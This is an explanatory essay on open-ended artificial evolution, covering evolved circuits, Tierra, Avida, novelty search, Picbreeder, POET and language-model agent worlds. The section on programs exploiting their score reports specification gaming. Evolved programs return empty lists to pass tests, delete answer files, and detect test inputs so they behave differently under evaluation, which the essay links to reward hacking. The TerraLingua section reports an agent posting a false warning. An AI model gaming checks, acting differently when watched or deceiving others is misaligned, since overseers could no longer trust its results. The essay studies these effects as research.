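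The radio was also useless to Layzell, who wanted an oscillator. These circuits would presumably have failed as soon as someone switched off the computers. Even the real oscillators depended on odd features of their surroundings. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was attached. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones could change an oscillator's frequency by 30%.

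### Creatures that fell over

Karl Sims's virtual creatures of 1994 are jointed bodies made of blocks that move in a simulated physical world. The genotype describes both the body and the network that controls its joints, and both can grow during a run. Sims typically used 300 creatures, let the best fifth reproduce, and continued for 50 to 100 generations. Runs that rewarded swimming produced paddlers, tail-waggers and long bodies that wound through the water like snakes. On land, some creatures hopped and others crept like inchworms.

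Sims designed none of these bodies, and a creature with a new set of limbs is more than a variation on its ancestors. But every creature was made of blocks, joints and control elements from his list and could sense only joint angles, contact and light, so nothing like the evolved radio could have appeared among them.

Sims's first attempts to evolve walking went badly. He scored creatures on their average speed over ten simulated seconds, and they became tall and rigid and fell over, some turning somersaults to get further. He had to let each body settle on the ground before measuring its speed. In water, some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that errors built up in the simulator's simple step-by-step calculation of motion and propelled them at impossible speeds. The video on Sims's page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes outtakes of such cheating.

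### Programs that exploit their score

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 first-hand accounts of surprises like these. In many of them, candidates met the letter of the fitness function and defeated its purpose:

- A program that repairs software by evolution had to fix a faulty sorting routine. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and the "repaired" routine always returned an empty list, which is never out of order.
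- In another experiment the score compared a program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and all its rivals received perfect scores.
- An evolved lens system performed twice as well as the best earlier designs. One of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.
- Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from getting faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Programs evolved that recognised the inputs used in the test and stopped copying themselves until it was over.

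Selection produces both the inventions and the exploits, because it copies whatever scores well, for whatever reason. Engineers never consider most possible designs. Nearly all of these are bad, but a few are good, and an algorithm without an engineer's habits will try both kinds. Unless the score rules out a 20-metre lens, the algorithm can produce one just as it can produce an oddly bent antenna. Exploits are also often easier to reach, because far more genotypes produce a falling tower than a working pair of legs.

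Sometimes the solution that evolution finds easily is also a good one. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small wheeled robots that drove towards a light, and many of the robots got there by spinning. They found that a huge part of the search space produced spinning, while the textbook solution needed a delicate balance and occupied a tiny part. Spinning also worked better at high speed and was less affected by differences between individual robots.

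Whether a result counts as an invention or an exploit can depend on what the experimenter wanted. Antoine Cully's team searched for the fastest way a six-legged robot could walk with each foot on the ground for a given share of the time. They assumed the robot could not walk without its feet touching the ground, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues class this as a legitimate solution because the team was looking for ways to walk with damaged legs, though the team would have called it a bug if they had wanted the robot to carry a tray.

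Experimenters usually respond to an exploit by changing the score or forbidding the trick. This worked for the software-repair program, which then produced properly corrected code, but it does not always work. A group of physicists searching for new arrangements of carbon atoms gave up after the algorithm exploited two gaps in their model, the first time by putting all the atoms in the same place. Every prohibition also rules out some designs that nobody has thought of yet. Bird and Layzell acknowledge that tighter constraints would make evolved circuits easier to understand, but those constraints would also have prevented the radio.

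Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in evolutionary computation. Their evidence shows that surprise occurs in many kinds of system, but not how often, because they chose the best stories from 90 that researchers volunteered. They also point to AI safety research, where people call the same problem reward hacking.

### Later work

The evolved radio has had few successors. According to *Metasensor* (2024), a proposal for evolving robot sensors, research on the subject still mostly consists of choosing and arranging sensors from a designer's library. The ST5 team later evolved, built and tested an antenna element for a planned communications satellite. A single evolved design met two specifications that had called for separate elements.

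Human-competitive results now have an annual prize, the Humies, awarded at GECCO, the field's main conference. *Humies Awards* (2024) lists a bronze medal for a method of arranging the blocks of a computer chip. A 2025 silver medal went to work that used a language model to write algorithms for designing light-controlling structures. The 2026 finalists include evolved quantum circuits and new ways of computing mathematical functions.

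### Where each run stops

All these runs had a task, and progress stopped once a candidate solved it. Thompson ran his algorithm for about 1,000 more generations after the last flaw disappeared, and the best circuit's behaviour did not visibly change. The ST5 fitness function gave no credit for improving the antenna's gain or electrical match beyond set values. Sims could get a different creature by starting a new run, but the population within each run tended to become uniform.

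Bird and Layzell compare their radio with the mammalian ear, whose bones evolved from ones that supported the gills of fish and later the jaw. Each new use built on the one before. Later circuits could have built on the radio in the same way, using its signal for some further purpose, but Layzell's score rewarded only a strong, steady output at 25 kilohertz.

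## Why artificial worlds stop producing new things

A world without a written score might avoid the dead end that Layzell's radio reached, since any new way of surviving would succeed there. Researchers have tested this idea since about 1990 with worlds of self-copying programs. These worlds usually produce a burst of inventions and then reach a novelty plateau, where they stop producing anything new in kind.

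### Tierra

Ray (1991) described Tierra, the most famous of these worlds, in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*. It began with one program of 80 instructions in a block of memory that could hold 60,000. Ray gave this program only the ability to copy itself. The program searched memory for the patterns that marked its beginning and end, and subtracted one address from the other to get its length. It then reserved a free block of that size, copied itself there one instruction at a time and released the copy as an independent program.

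The programs took turns on the processor. After about 400,000 steps, about 375 of them had filled 80% of the memory, and a routine called the reaper began deleting programs to make room. It generally removed the oldest first, but programs that caused errors moved up the queue. A program therefore left more descendants if it copied itself quickly and made few errors. The system also flipped a random bit about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Ray ran the programs on a simulated computer, partly because almost any mutation breaks a program written for a real one, and partly to keep evolving programs from spreading as viruses.

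Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps. One came from a single flipped bit, which turned the marker of the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant calculated its length as 45 instructions and copied only those, so its offspring had no copying routine. But Tierra let programs read and run each other's code, though not overwrite it, so the 45-instruction program used the copying routine of any suitable neighbour within reach. Being shorter, it competed well against its hosts. When hosts became scarce, most parasites could not find a copying routine and died, and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, like predators and prey.

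Then 79-instruction hosts evolved that resisted these parasites, and so did a 51-instruction parasite that could live alongside the resistant hosts. Hyper-parasites evolved later. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine did not return control. It loaded the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, which copied the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites extinct. The remaining programs were close relatives, and among them 61-instruction forms evolved that could reproduce only next to others like themselves, because each relied on a neighbour's code to find its own beginning. Finally, 27-instruction cheaters evolved that sat between these neighbours and intercepted the exchange.

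This is a good example of novelty in kind. Ray pointed out that a program's success at first depended only on how efficiently it copied itself. Later, success also depended on exploiting other programs and resisting exploitation, neither of which can be described in terms of programs copying themselves in isolation. He called the evolution in Tierra open-ended.

Longer runs were less encouraging. When the rules favoured neither large nor small programs, programs of 80 to 89 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps. Then, within a million or two steps, programs of roughly 400 to 800 instructions took over. No community later settled in a very different size range, and two died out soon after their programs grew even longer, probably because almost every copy contained errors. Taylor, Bedau and colleagues report in *Open-Ended Evolution* (2016), an account of a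 workshop in York, that each run of Tierra eventually reached a state in which the only new variants were neutral, meaning they reproduced no better or worse than the old ones. In *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (2020), Taylor traces the field of open-ended evolution research to this lack of continuing innovation in Tierra and similar systems.

### Avida and its stepping stones

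One possible reason for a plateau is that the next invention is too far away to reach by small useful steps. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) tested how much such steps matter. On their Avida platform, programs earned extra processor time by performing any of nine logic functions, each of which turns one or two 32-bit strings into a new string. The hardest, EQU, outputs a one wherever its two input strings agree and a zero wherever they differ.

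The programs had only one logic instruction, NAND, which outputs a zero if both inputs are one and a one otherwise. EQU takes at least five NANDs, and the shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions. Performing a function multiplied a program's processor time by 2ⁿ, where n is the smallest number of NANDs the function needs. The two easiest functions therefore doubled processor time, and EQU multiplied it by 32.

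Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but not perform any of the functions, and evolved for about 16,000 generations.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU tried more genotypes than those with all nine rewards, an average of about 21.5 million per population against 12.2 million, so they did not fail for lack of attempts. Both numbers are tiny compared with the roughly 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of the starting length.

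The middle row covers 36 different sets of rewards, and EQU evolved at least once under every set. So no single simpler function was necessary, but some simpler functions had to be useful. In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced mutation by mutation, EQU depended on 35 instructions, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. The mutation just before EQU appeared had destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared.

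The researchers chose the nine functions and set a reward for each. They expected the objection that they had "stacked the deck", and replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. That is a good answer if the question is whether mutation and selection can build something complex. Nobody told the programs which instructions to use, and the 23 successful populations took between 51 and 721 mutational steps to reach EQU. But the experiment cannot show that a world will produce its own intermediate stages. The population they traced eventually performed all nine functions and then had no further rewarded function to discover. In Tierra, by contrast, each new kind of program created an opportunity for the next, though only for a while.

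### Measuring novelty in a running system

Watching a world until it seems to stop producing new things is a poor way to detect a plateau, because an observer may get bored or miss something. In the 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed evolutionary activity statistics, which treat survival as evidence of usefulness. A researcher first chooses what counts as a component, such as a genotype or a gene. Each component has a counter that goes up by one for every time step the component exists.

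Some useless genotypes also last a long time by luck. To allow for this, the researcher runs a neutral control, often called a shadow. It has the same rates of birth, death and mutation as the real run, but the computer chooses at random which individuals reproduce and which die. If almost nothing in the control lasts longer than 200 steps, a genotype that does so in the real run probably lasted because it was useful, and the researcher counts it as a new adaptation.

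If D is the number of components present and aᵢ the counter of component i, the mean activity is

A = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_D) / D.

In this sense, a system's evolution is unbounded if new components keep passing the threshold while D or A grows without levelling off. It is bounded if new adaptations keep appearing but D and A both level off.

These statistics combine every kind of success into the same few numbers. At the York workshop, Emily Dolson proposed separating four things that might stop: change in the population, the arrival of new strategies, growth in the complexity of the most complex individual, and growth in meaningful diversity. In 2019 she and three colleagues turned this list into a set of measures called MODES. MODES discards lineages that soon die out, which removes most harmful mutants, and ignores parts of a genotype that don't affect fitness. It then compares what is left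 with earlier snapshots. A population that alternates forever between two types scores on change every time but not on novelty after the first cycle.

### Fossils, Geb and the value of a pass

Bedau and colleagues applied activity statistics to the fossil record, using families of organisms as the components, and found unbounded evolution. They used no neutral control because they thought a family had to be well adapted to appear in the fossil record. The statistics showed bounded evolution in Evita, an artificial world similar to Tierra. Taylor found much the same pattern in Cosmos, a more elaborate relative of Tierra.

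Geb was the first artificial world to pass the test. Its simulated agents have evolving neural networks, and they reproduce and fight without any fitness function. Its creator, Alastair Channon, reported behaviours such as following, fleeing and mimicking. Geb also passed Channon's stricter version of the test. As of 2016, Taylor and colleagues knew of only one other artificial world that had passed the original test, and nobody seemed to have tried the stricter version on it.

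It is unclear how much passing the test means. Channon pointed out that a trivial system can produce new adaptations for ever. For example, if selection favours longer strings of bits, each extra bit is a new adaptation. He therefore also requires growing evidence of adaptive success. Andrew Stout and Lee Spector tried to pass the test with systems that nobody would call lifelike, and found that Channon's stricter version was important for excluding such systems.

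Choosing the components beforehand can also make researchers miss novelty. David Ackley argued that a researcher who counts only cells will not notice when cells combine into animals, although that may be the most important novelty of all. The fossil comparison is uneven for a similar reason, since biologists group many species into a family, while a component in an artificial world is usually as small as a genotype.

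Channon acknowledged that the behaviours in Geb became harder and harder to see as evolution went on, so the numbers indicate continuing adaptation but don't show what the agents have learned to do. He also said that no work up to then had conclusively shown a long sequence of evolved behaviours. Geb's result is therefore good evidence that artificial evolution doesn't always stop adapting, but much weaker evidence that it keeps producing new kinds of things.

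### Four explanations

Perhaps these worlds need more time, but a shortage of generations cannot be the whole explanation. Some people at York thought researchers should assume a system is unbounded until they find a reason why it isn't. Tierra gives this view some support, because its longest period of stability lasted more than a billion steps and still ended. So does Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with *E. coli*, in which fitness has kept rising along a curve with no ceiling. One population evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen only after more than 30,000 generations. However, most digital systems can run through that many generations in less than a day.

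The size of the world is a bigger difference. Each of Lenski's flasks holds hundreds of millions of bacteria, while his Avida populations had 3,600 programs. Ackley proposed that when a world reaches a limit, adding memory or space should raise the limit, however often this is repeated. Channon tested the idea on Geb by enlarging the world and the maximum size of the neural networks together. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) reports that the complexity of the most complex agent increased, but only logarithmically, so each doubling adds the same amount. If one doubling adds one unit of complexity, ten more units require a world 1,024 times as large.

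A third explanation is that the inhabitants have too few ways to affect each other and their surroundings. Arend Hintze built a deliberately simple world in which a genome is a list of the moves "left", "right" and "forward", and agents score more for visiting squares that few others visit. Genomes became steadily more complex and varied, and Hintze argued that the system met every proposed requirement for open-ended evolution, but the agents evolved only more wandering. Taylor disputes that it met the requirements and blames the dull result on the fixed meaning of the genes. "Left" always means "left", and the world has no physics through which a sequence of moves could have any further effect. In Sims's world, a gene described a block or a joint, and whether that made a fin or a leg depended on water, gravity and the rest of the body.

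A richer environment is not enough by itself, though. Steen Rasmussen, who works on simple artificial cells, found in simulations that evolution only optimised their metabolic rate, and he thinks they need a richer environment. But he warned that adding chemicals without a plan is likely to produce "black tar".

The last explanation is that individuals in these worlds cannot join to form larger individuals. Cells did this when they formed animals, and each such transition created a new population that could evolve. Programs in Tierra cooperated, but they never became parts of a larger program that reproduced as a unit. Guillaume Beslon and Ackley both noted that this process must also end, because larger individuals need more resources and so form smaller populations, and Ackley pictured the final stage as a single individual that lives forever.

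These explanations can all be true at once. A larger world helps little if its agents can only turn left and right, and a rich chemistry may need a lot of time and space before it produces anything interesting.

### When the number of possible entities grows with their size

Hiroki Sayama's Hash Chemistry models directly test the idea of larger individuals. In most artificial worlds, the designer must decide how the world treats each kind of entity, which is difficult for kinds that don't exist yet. Sayama used a hash function, a fixed recipe that turns any data into a random-looking number and always gives the same number for the same data. This function can score a single particle or a group of any size, so groups can compete as units without new rules.

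The number of possible competitors increases very quickly with size. 1,000 types of particle can form 500,500 different pairs and 167,167,000 different groups of three. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of N entities scores N/(N + 1) on average, which is about 0.999 for single particles and 0.999998 for pairs. A better competitor almost always exists at some larger size, although the gains shrink. Sayama calls this growth in possibilities a "cardinality leap".

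*Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, July 2026) reviews the family and extends its latest member. The original version was slow, and its entities stopped growing. A faster version without space produced continuous adaptation and unlimited growth, but little diversity and no ecology. In the latest version, an entity is a connected pattern of coloured cells on a square grid. The computer picks two occupied cells at random, scores the patterns they belong to and copies the winner over the loser, with some deaths and mutations.

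Horiguchi and Sayama ran this model on grids of different sizes for 20,000 steps. On grids up to 300 cells wide, the average pattern size settled at two or three cells, but the number of distinct patterns that had ever reproduced kept rising. In 50% to 70% of runs on grids at least 320 cells wide, one pattern grew to tens of thousands of cells, occupied about 65% of the grid and took over reproduction.

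The cause was how the computer picked competitors. If a pattern has s of the N occupied cells, its probability of entering a contest is about 2s/N, so large patterns get more chances to be copied whatever their score. On small grids, the edges cut off growing patterns before they could take over. When the researchers removed the edges by joining opposite sides of the grid, 29 of 30 runs ended in a takeover, even on grids only 200 cells wide.

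Neither outcome looks like a continuing supply of new kinds of things. On the small grids, the count keeps rising because the earlier model's 1,000 cell types allow 4 million patterns of two cells and 20 billion of three, so a run can find new ones for a very long time without producing anything but tiny patterns. On the large grids, the extra space removed one limit and individuals became enormous, but their size let a single winner fill the world.

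Changing the interactions was more promising. In another set of runs, the result of some contests depended on which two patterns met, so A could beat B, B could beat C and C could beat A. Runs produced the greatest variety of patterns when about 40% of contests worked this way. When all of them did, patterns stayed small and simple. Making contests local also helped patterns grow. These results support the explanation that artificial worlds stop producing new things because their interactions are poor, but every interaction in the model is still a contest over which pattern gets copied, and a pattern can win in a new way only by having a different number.

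### Worlds of language-model agents

Language models seem to offer a way to avoid limiting agents to a fixed list of interactions, because they can write anything. In the best-known early experiment, language-model agents lived in a simulated town and developed lasting social habits, but the town hardly changed and they could not starve. Other researchers gave agents roles and goals in short scenes, or made them gather food to survive. *TerraLingua*, a March 2026 paper from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, adds things that outlast the agents that make them.

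Its world is a 50-by-50 grid. Each run starts with 20 agents, all controlled by copies of the same language model. An agent must eat to survive and lives for at most 100 steps. It can move, send messages, give or steal energy, and produce offspring that inherit its personality traits with small mutations. It can also write a text, called an artifact, and leave it in the world for others to read, edit or destroy. The model's parameters never change, so any lasting progress has to accumulate in these texts.

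The researchers tested eight sets of conditions, running each five times for up to 3,000 steps. A second language model, which could not affect the world, read the records afterwards. It compared every artifact with all the earlier ones in the same run, rated its novelty from 0 to 5, and identified which earlier artifacts had influenced it. Separate measures of vocabulary, grammar and predictability gave a complexity score. The table covers four of the conditions. Its novelty column gives the share of all artifacts rated above 4.2, and the other columns give averages.

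| Condition | Steps survived | Artifacts per agent | Highly novel | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: scarce food, readable artifacts | 1,671 | 5.31 | 0.21% | 0.68 |
| Instructions to be creative | 108 | 9.62 | 0.19% | 0.73 |
| Nobody can read artifacts | 2,251 | 3.29 | 0.12% | 0.60 |
| Plentiful food, longer memory | 419 | 3.70 | 1.06% | 0.63 |

Agents told to be creative wrote a great deal but neglected to eat and reproduce, and they soon died out. In the basic condition, agents shared food maps, divided up work and wrote guides that later generations extended. The longest chain of influence in a run averaged 175 links, compared with 102 when food was plentiful. One agent posted a false warning about poor food in the south to keep others away. Late in one run, some agents ordered everyone to report to a "command hub", and others responded with manifestos for freedom.

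The researchers conclude that the system supports open-ended cultural evolution, because artifacts persisted, built on one another and became complex. The evidence for accumulation is fairly strong, since chains of influence stayed short when agents could not read each other's texts. The evidence for continuing novelty is weaker. Most artifacts received a novelty score of zero, and in the basic condition only 0.4% scored above 3. These scores are totalled over whole runs, so we cannot tell from them whether new ideas were still appearing at the same rate near the end. Populations also often died out before the 3,000 steps ended, which makes it hard to distinguish a plateau from early extinction.

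The manifestos appeared after step 2,600, so at least one run was still producing new types of text late on. They were new to that world, but the language model had learned from human writing, which is full of manifestos, guides and orders. Artifacts also cannot change the physical rules, so an agent can write a plan for a food store but cannot build one. The researchers suggest adding objects and working code that alter the environment, so that an invention could change what later agents can do.

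## Searching for novelty instead of a goal

Worlds of self-copying programs usually reach a plateau, and algorithms given an explicit goal stop when they reach it or get stuck on the way. In 2008, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed rewarding candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones. They thought this could keep producing new things and also reach some goals more reliably than aiming at them.

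### The argument against goals

A fitness function usually measures how close a candidate comes to a goal. This works if the intermediate candidates that lead to the goal also score well. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, argue that they often don't when the goal is ambitious. People descend from flatworms, for example, but a breeder trying to produce people by keeping the most human-looking animals would have had no reason to keep a flatworm. Lehman and Stanley think most fitness functions rest on what John Stuart Mill called a fallacy, the assumption that the conditions of a phenomenon must resemble it. The more ambitious the goal, the less its early "stepping stones" resemble it, and the less useful the score is for finding them.

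The Avida researchers could reward useful steps towards their hardest logic function because they knew which simpler functions might help. For an ambitious goal, nobody may know which steps are useful.

Lehman and Stanley also point out that nature, mathematics and art have produced a great deal without a final goal. One might object that natural selection does have a goal, reproduction. They answer that large, complex organisms reproduce more slowly than single cells, so reproductive efficiency cannot explain complexity. This answer is inadequate, because selection favours whatever outbreeds its local competitors, and a slow breeder can do that where bacteria cannot live. Still, nature does not select animals for their resemblance to some future species.

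### The algorithm

Lehman and Stanley, in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), introduced novelty search. It is an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with a different score. The researcher first writes a behaviour descriptor, the list of measurements by which the algorithm judges whether two candidates behave differently. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used only the point where it stopped. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

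1. Run a new candidate and record its behaviour.
2. Find the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates.
3. Calculate the candidate's score, which is its mean distance from those k behaviours: ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Copy and mutate the candidates with the highest scores.

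The archive discourages the population from returning to places it has already explored. In the maze experiments, k was 15. The threshold fell by 5% whenever 2,500 evaluations added nothing to the archive, and rose by 20% whenever they added more than four candidates.

Novelty search can work without trying everything, which would take far too long, because a huge number of genotypes produce the same behaviour, and a robot in a walled maze can stop in only so many places. Lehman and Stanley also expect simple behaviours to run out. A two-legged robot's first attempts all end in a fall, and a score for distance may reward falling as far as possible, as it did with Sims's toppling creatures. Novelty search rewards new ways of falling until few are left, and then a robot has to stay up for a while to do anything new.

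### A dead end by hand

Suppose a robot starts six squares west of its goal. A corridor leads straight towards the goal but ends at a wall after three squares. The only open route goes four squares north, six east and four south. Three robots have already stopped in the dead end, k is 3, and the archive keeps every robot.

| Where a new robot stops | Distance from goal | Novelty now | Novelty after three robots stop at the first corner |
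|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| First corner of the open route | 7.2 | 5 | 0 |
| Second corner | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Goal | 0 | 3 | 3 |

An algorithm that rewards closeness to the goal keeps the robots in the dead end. A robot that never moves is six squares from the goal, and it scores better than one that reaches the first corner. To outscore the robots in the dead end, a mutant would have to cover at least 12 of the 14 squares of the open route after a single mutation.

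Novelty search gives a score of 0 to another robot that stops in the dead end and 5 to a robot that stops at the first corner. Once three robots have stopped at that corner, stopping there also scores 0, while the second corner still scores 5. The goal is four squares from the second corner, and a robot that stops on it scores 3 only because no other robot has stopped there.

### The maze experiments

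Lehman and Stanley tested this on two simulated mazes with dead ends near the goal. Each robot had six sensors for walls and four for the direction of the goal, and it was given 400 time steps in the maze. A small neural network controlled the robot, and evolution could add parts to the network. They ran each method 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run. In a control, the computer assigned fitness at random.

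| Map | What earned a reward | Successful runs out of 40 | Average evaluations to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Novelty | 40 | 18,274 |
| Medium | Closeness to the goal | 40 | 56,334 |
| Medium | Random | 21 | Not reported |
| Hard | Novelty | 39 | 35,109 |
| Hard | Closeness to the goal | 3 | Not reported |
| Hard | Random | 4 | Not reported |

On the hard map, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than chance. The algorithm could solve the maze, since it did so almost every time with the novelty score.

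The goal-driven runs used a poor score, though. Distance measured along the corridors would have led robots out of the dead ends, but a researcher can write that score only after finding the way through. The descriptor also helped novelty search somewhat. Lehman and Stanley described each robot by where it stopped because the task was to reach a place, and a robot can't visit every part of a small maze without reaching the goal.

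In the 2011 paper, Lehman and Stanley tested 360 randomly generated mazes that were not designed to mislead. Novelty search again solved significantly more of them than either alternative, but all three methods did worse as the route grew longer, and few mazes with a shortest route above 80 squares could be solved reliably by any of them. Lehman and Stanley call novelty search "no panacea" and suspect that some goals are out of reach for any search that starts from random candidates.

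### Picbreeder

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. It showed each visitor 15 images, each drawn by a small network of mathematical functions that turned a pixel's position into a shade of grey or a colour. The visitor picked the ones they liked, and the software mutated and recombined their networks to make the next 15. Visitors could publish a result, and others could continue from it. The site as a whole had no target, yet people found cars, butterflies, faces and a well-known skull. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the people who picked them weren't looking for a skull.

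Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, used six Picbreeder images as targets. They kept Picbreeder's encoding and evolutionary algorithm, but a fitness function now compared each image with the target pixel by pixel. They ran the search 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations of 150 images each.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 |
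|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

People had reached the skull after seeing about 1,100 images, whereas each failed run tried 4.5 million. Even the successful runs produced clumsy networks, with an average of 26 connections for the crescent, against seven in the original. Woolley and Stanley explain that the score rewarded small patches that made an image look more like the target, while the useful early images had the right structure, such as symmetry, but looked nothing like the target. A more accurate comparison would have given those early images even lower scores.

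The experiment shows that resemblance was a bad guide to these pictures, but not that people would have done better with the same task. Nobody had asked Picbreeder's visitors for that skull, and finding some interesting picture is much easier than finding one chosen in advance. Woolley and Stanley partly accept this. They report that visitors who arrived wanting a particular image were often frustrated, and suggest that the real achievement was a steady supply of interesting pictures. The runs also removed both human judgement and the freedom from a target, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

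### Picbreeder without people

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by keeping the website's procedure but replacing the visitors with vision-language models, which can interpret images and text. In most runs the model was Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, it chose whether to start from a published image or from scratch, selected parents for 20 generations, and published one result with a title. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, and other copies of the model rated the images.

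The models found recognisable cars, skulls and animals, but they published dozens of near-copies and kept reusing the same few as parents. They also took smaller steps than people did. One human line of descent went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. A comparable line from the models went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a bonnet ornament and then a car.

The researchers measured how well each collection depicted 1,824 everyday things and how much its images varied in appearance and meaning. Higher numbers are better.

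| Who chose the images | Everyday things | Spread in appearance | Spread in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Model, standard settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

With standard settings, the model was almost as good as people at making recognisable pictures but hardly better than chance at making varied ones. Replacing a quarter of its selections with random actions increased the variety. So did giving it a different personality for each session, such as a bored teenager or a collector of shiny pebbles. With 1,000 personalities, its images varied in meaning as much as people's did, but 10% to 20% of them were noisy patterns that seem to have confused the software that described them. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did worse and often kept making mushrooms.

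This search still had something of a goal, because the models had instructions to evolve images that resembled familiar objects. Picbreeder's visitors had no such instructions, and that difference may be one reason why the ancestors of the car were already parts of cars. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that removing the target is enough. Picbreeder also depended on thousands of people who liked different things.

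### The best candidate of each type

Pure novelty search doesn't improve a solution once it has found one. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes in full MAP-Elites, an algorithm that searches for both variety and quality. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features, such as a robot's height and weight. The computer divides the possible combinations of features into cells, so one cell might hold tall, light robots. It first fills some cells with random candidates. Then it repeatedly mutates a randomly chosen candidate and measures the offspring to find its cell. The offspring goes into that cell if the cell is empty, and replaces the occupant if it performs better.

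A slow, heavy robot therefore survives if it is the best of its type, and its descendants may be good at something else. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of some successful candidates and found that it passed through distant parts of the map. In their first test, small neural networks had to recognise patterns on a grid of eight pixels. MAP-Elites filled more cells than three other methods and also found better individual networks, even though one of those methods searched only for the best network.

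In a second test, with simulated soft robots, it produced far more variety, but its best robot was not significantly better. One run produced a quick creature like a rabbit and, as the share of bone increased, slower ones like a turtle with a heavy shell. The data were preliminary, and some runs had not finished.

The map for the soft robots had 16,384 cells (128 × 128), and the algorithm could never add a new feature to it. Mouret and Clune conclude that MAP-Elites "cannot exhibit open-ended evolution". In nature, by contrast, beavers build dams that create habitats for species that could not have lived there before.

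### Problems that evolve with their solvers

POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, adds new problems as it runs. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tested it on a simulated two-legged walker. The program started with flat ground and one untrained walker. It then did three things over and over:

- It mutated the obstacle courses whose walkers were doing well, changing the height of stumps, the width of gaps or the roughness of the ground. It kept a new course only if an existing walker found it neither hopeless nor trivial, and it gave priority to unusual courses.
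- It trained each walker on its own course.
- It tried walkers on each other's courses and replaced any that a visitor could beat.

In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch. The program moved a copy of it to a course with small stumps, where it tripped often but eventually learned to stand up and jump. The program then put this upright walker back on flat ground, where it replaced the crouching one and, with more training, scored 349 points. With the same amount of training on flat ground alone, the original walker still crouched and scored only 309.

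Wang and colleagues then took five hard courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each. A walker needed 230 points to pass, and the best score in any of these runs was 39.6. Most walkers had learned to stop in front of the first difficult obstacle, because they lost 100 points for falling. Training walkers on a series of gradually harder courses also failed to match POET's results on its more difficult courses. When the researchers stopped walkers from moving between courses, POET solved no course in the hardest category.

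These comparisons are biased towards POET because the researchers chose courses it had already solved. The Picbreeder targets have the same bias. Wang and colleagues say that POET cannot guarantee reaching any particular target, and neither experiment shows how well a search without a goal would do on a problem that someone needs solved. The mazes, though small, are better evidence on that point because Lehman and Stanley fixed the goal before the runs.

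POET's supply of problems is also limited. A course consists of stumps, gaps, steps and rough ground, each with a maximum size, so the program can eventually reach the hardest settings. According to *Enhanced POET* (2020), which extends the method, the original also had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

### Who decides what is different

The main objection to all these methods is that a person still decides what counts as different. Lehman and Stanley themselves say that the measure of novelty "must be fitted to the domain". If they had described maze robots by how many times they turned, the algorithm could have kept collecting robots that spin on the spot. The user of MAP-Elites chooses the features, and the designers of POET chose the obstacles. On this view, the researcher still specifies which kinds of answer are worth having, though no longer the answer itself.

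Lehman and Stanley partly answer this objection by showing that the descriptor can be much less specific than a robot's stopping point. Novelty search still solved mazes when they used 400 numbers to describe nearly all of a robot's path. But most of the differences a broad descriptor captures are boring.

Zhang and colleagues designed OMNI to screen out boring variations by asking a language model what is interesting. They reason that such a model has learned from a vast amount of text in which people write about what interests and bores them. In one test, an agent in a simplified two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft could practise 15 interesting tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe, 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 impossible ones. One training method picked tasks at random. Another favoured tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing.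 OMNI also favoured those tasks, but made any task the language model labelled boring a thousand times less likely to be picked.

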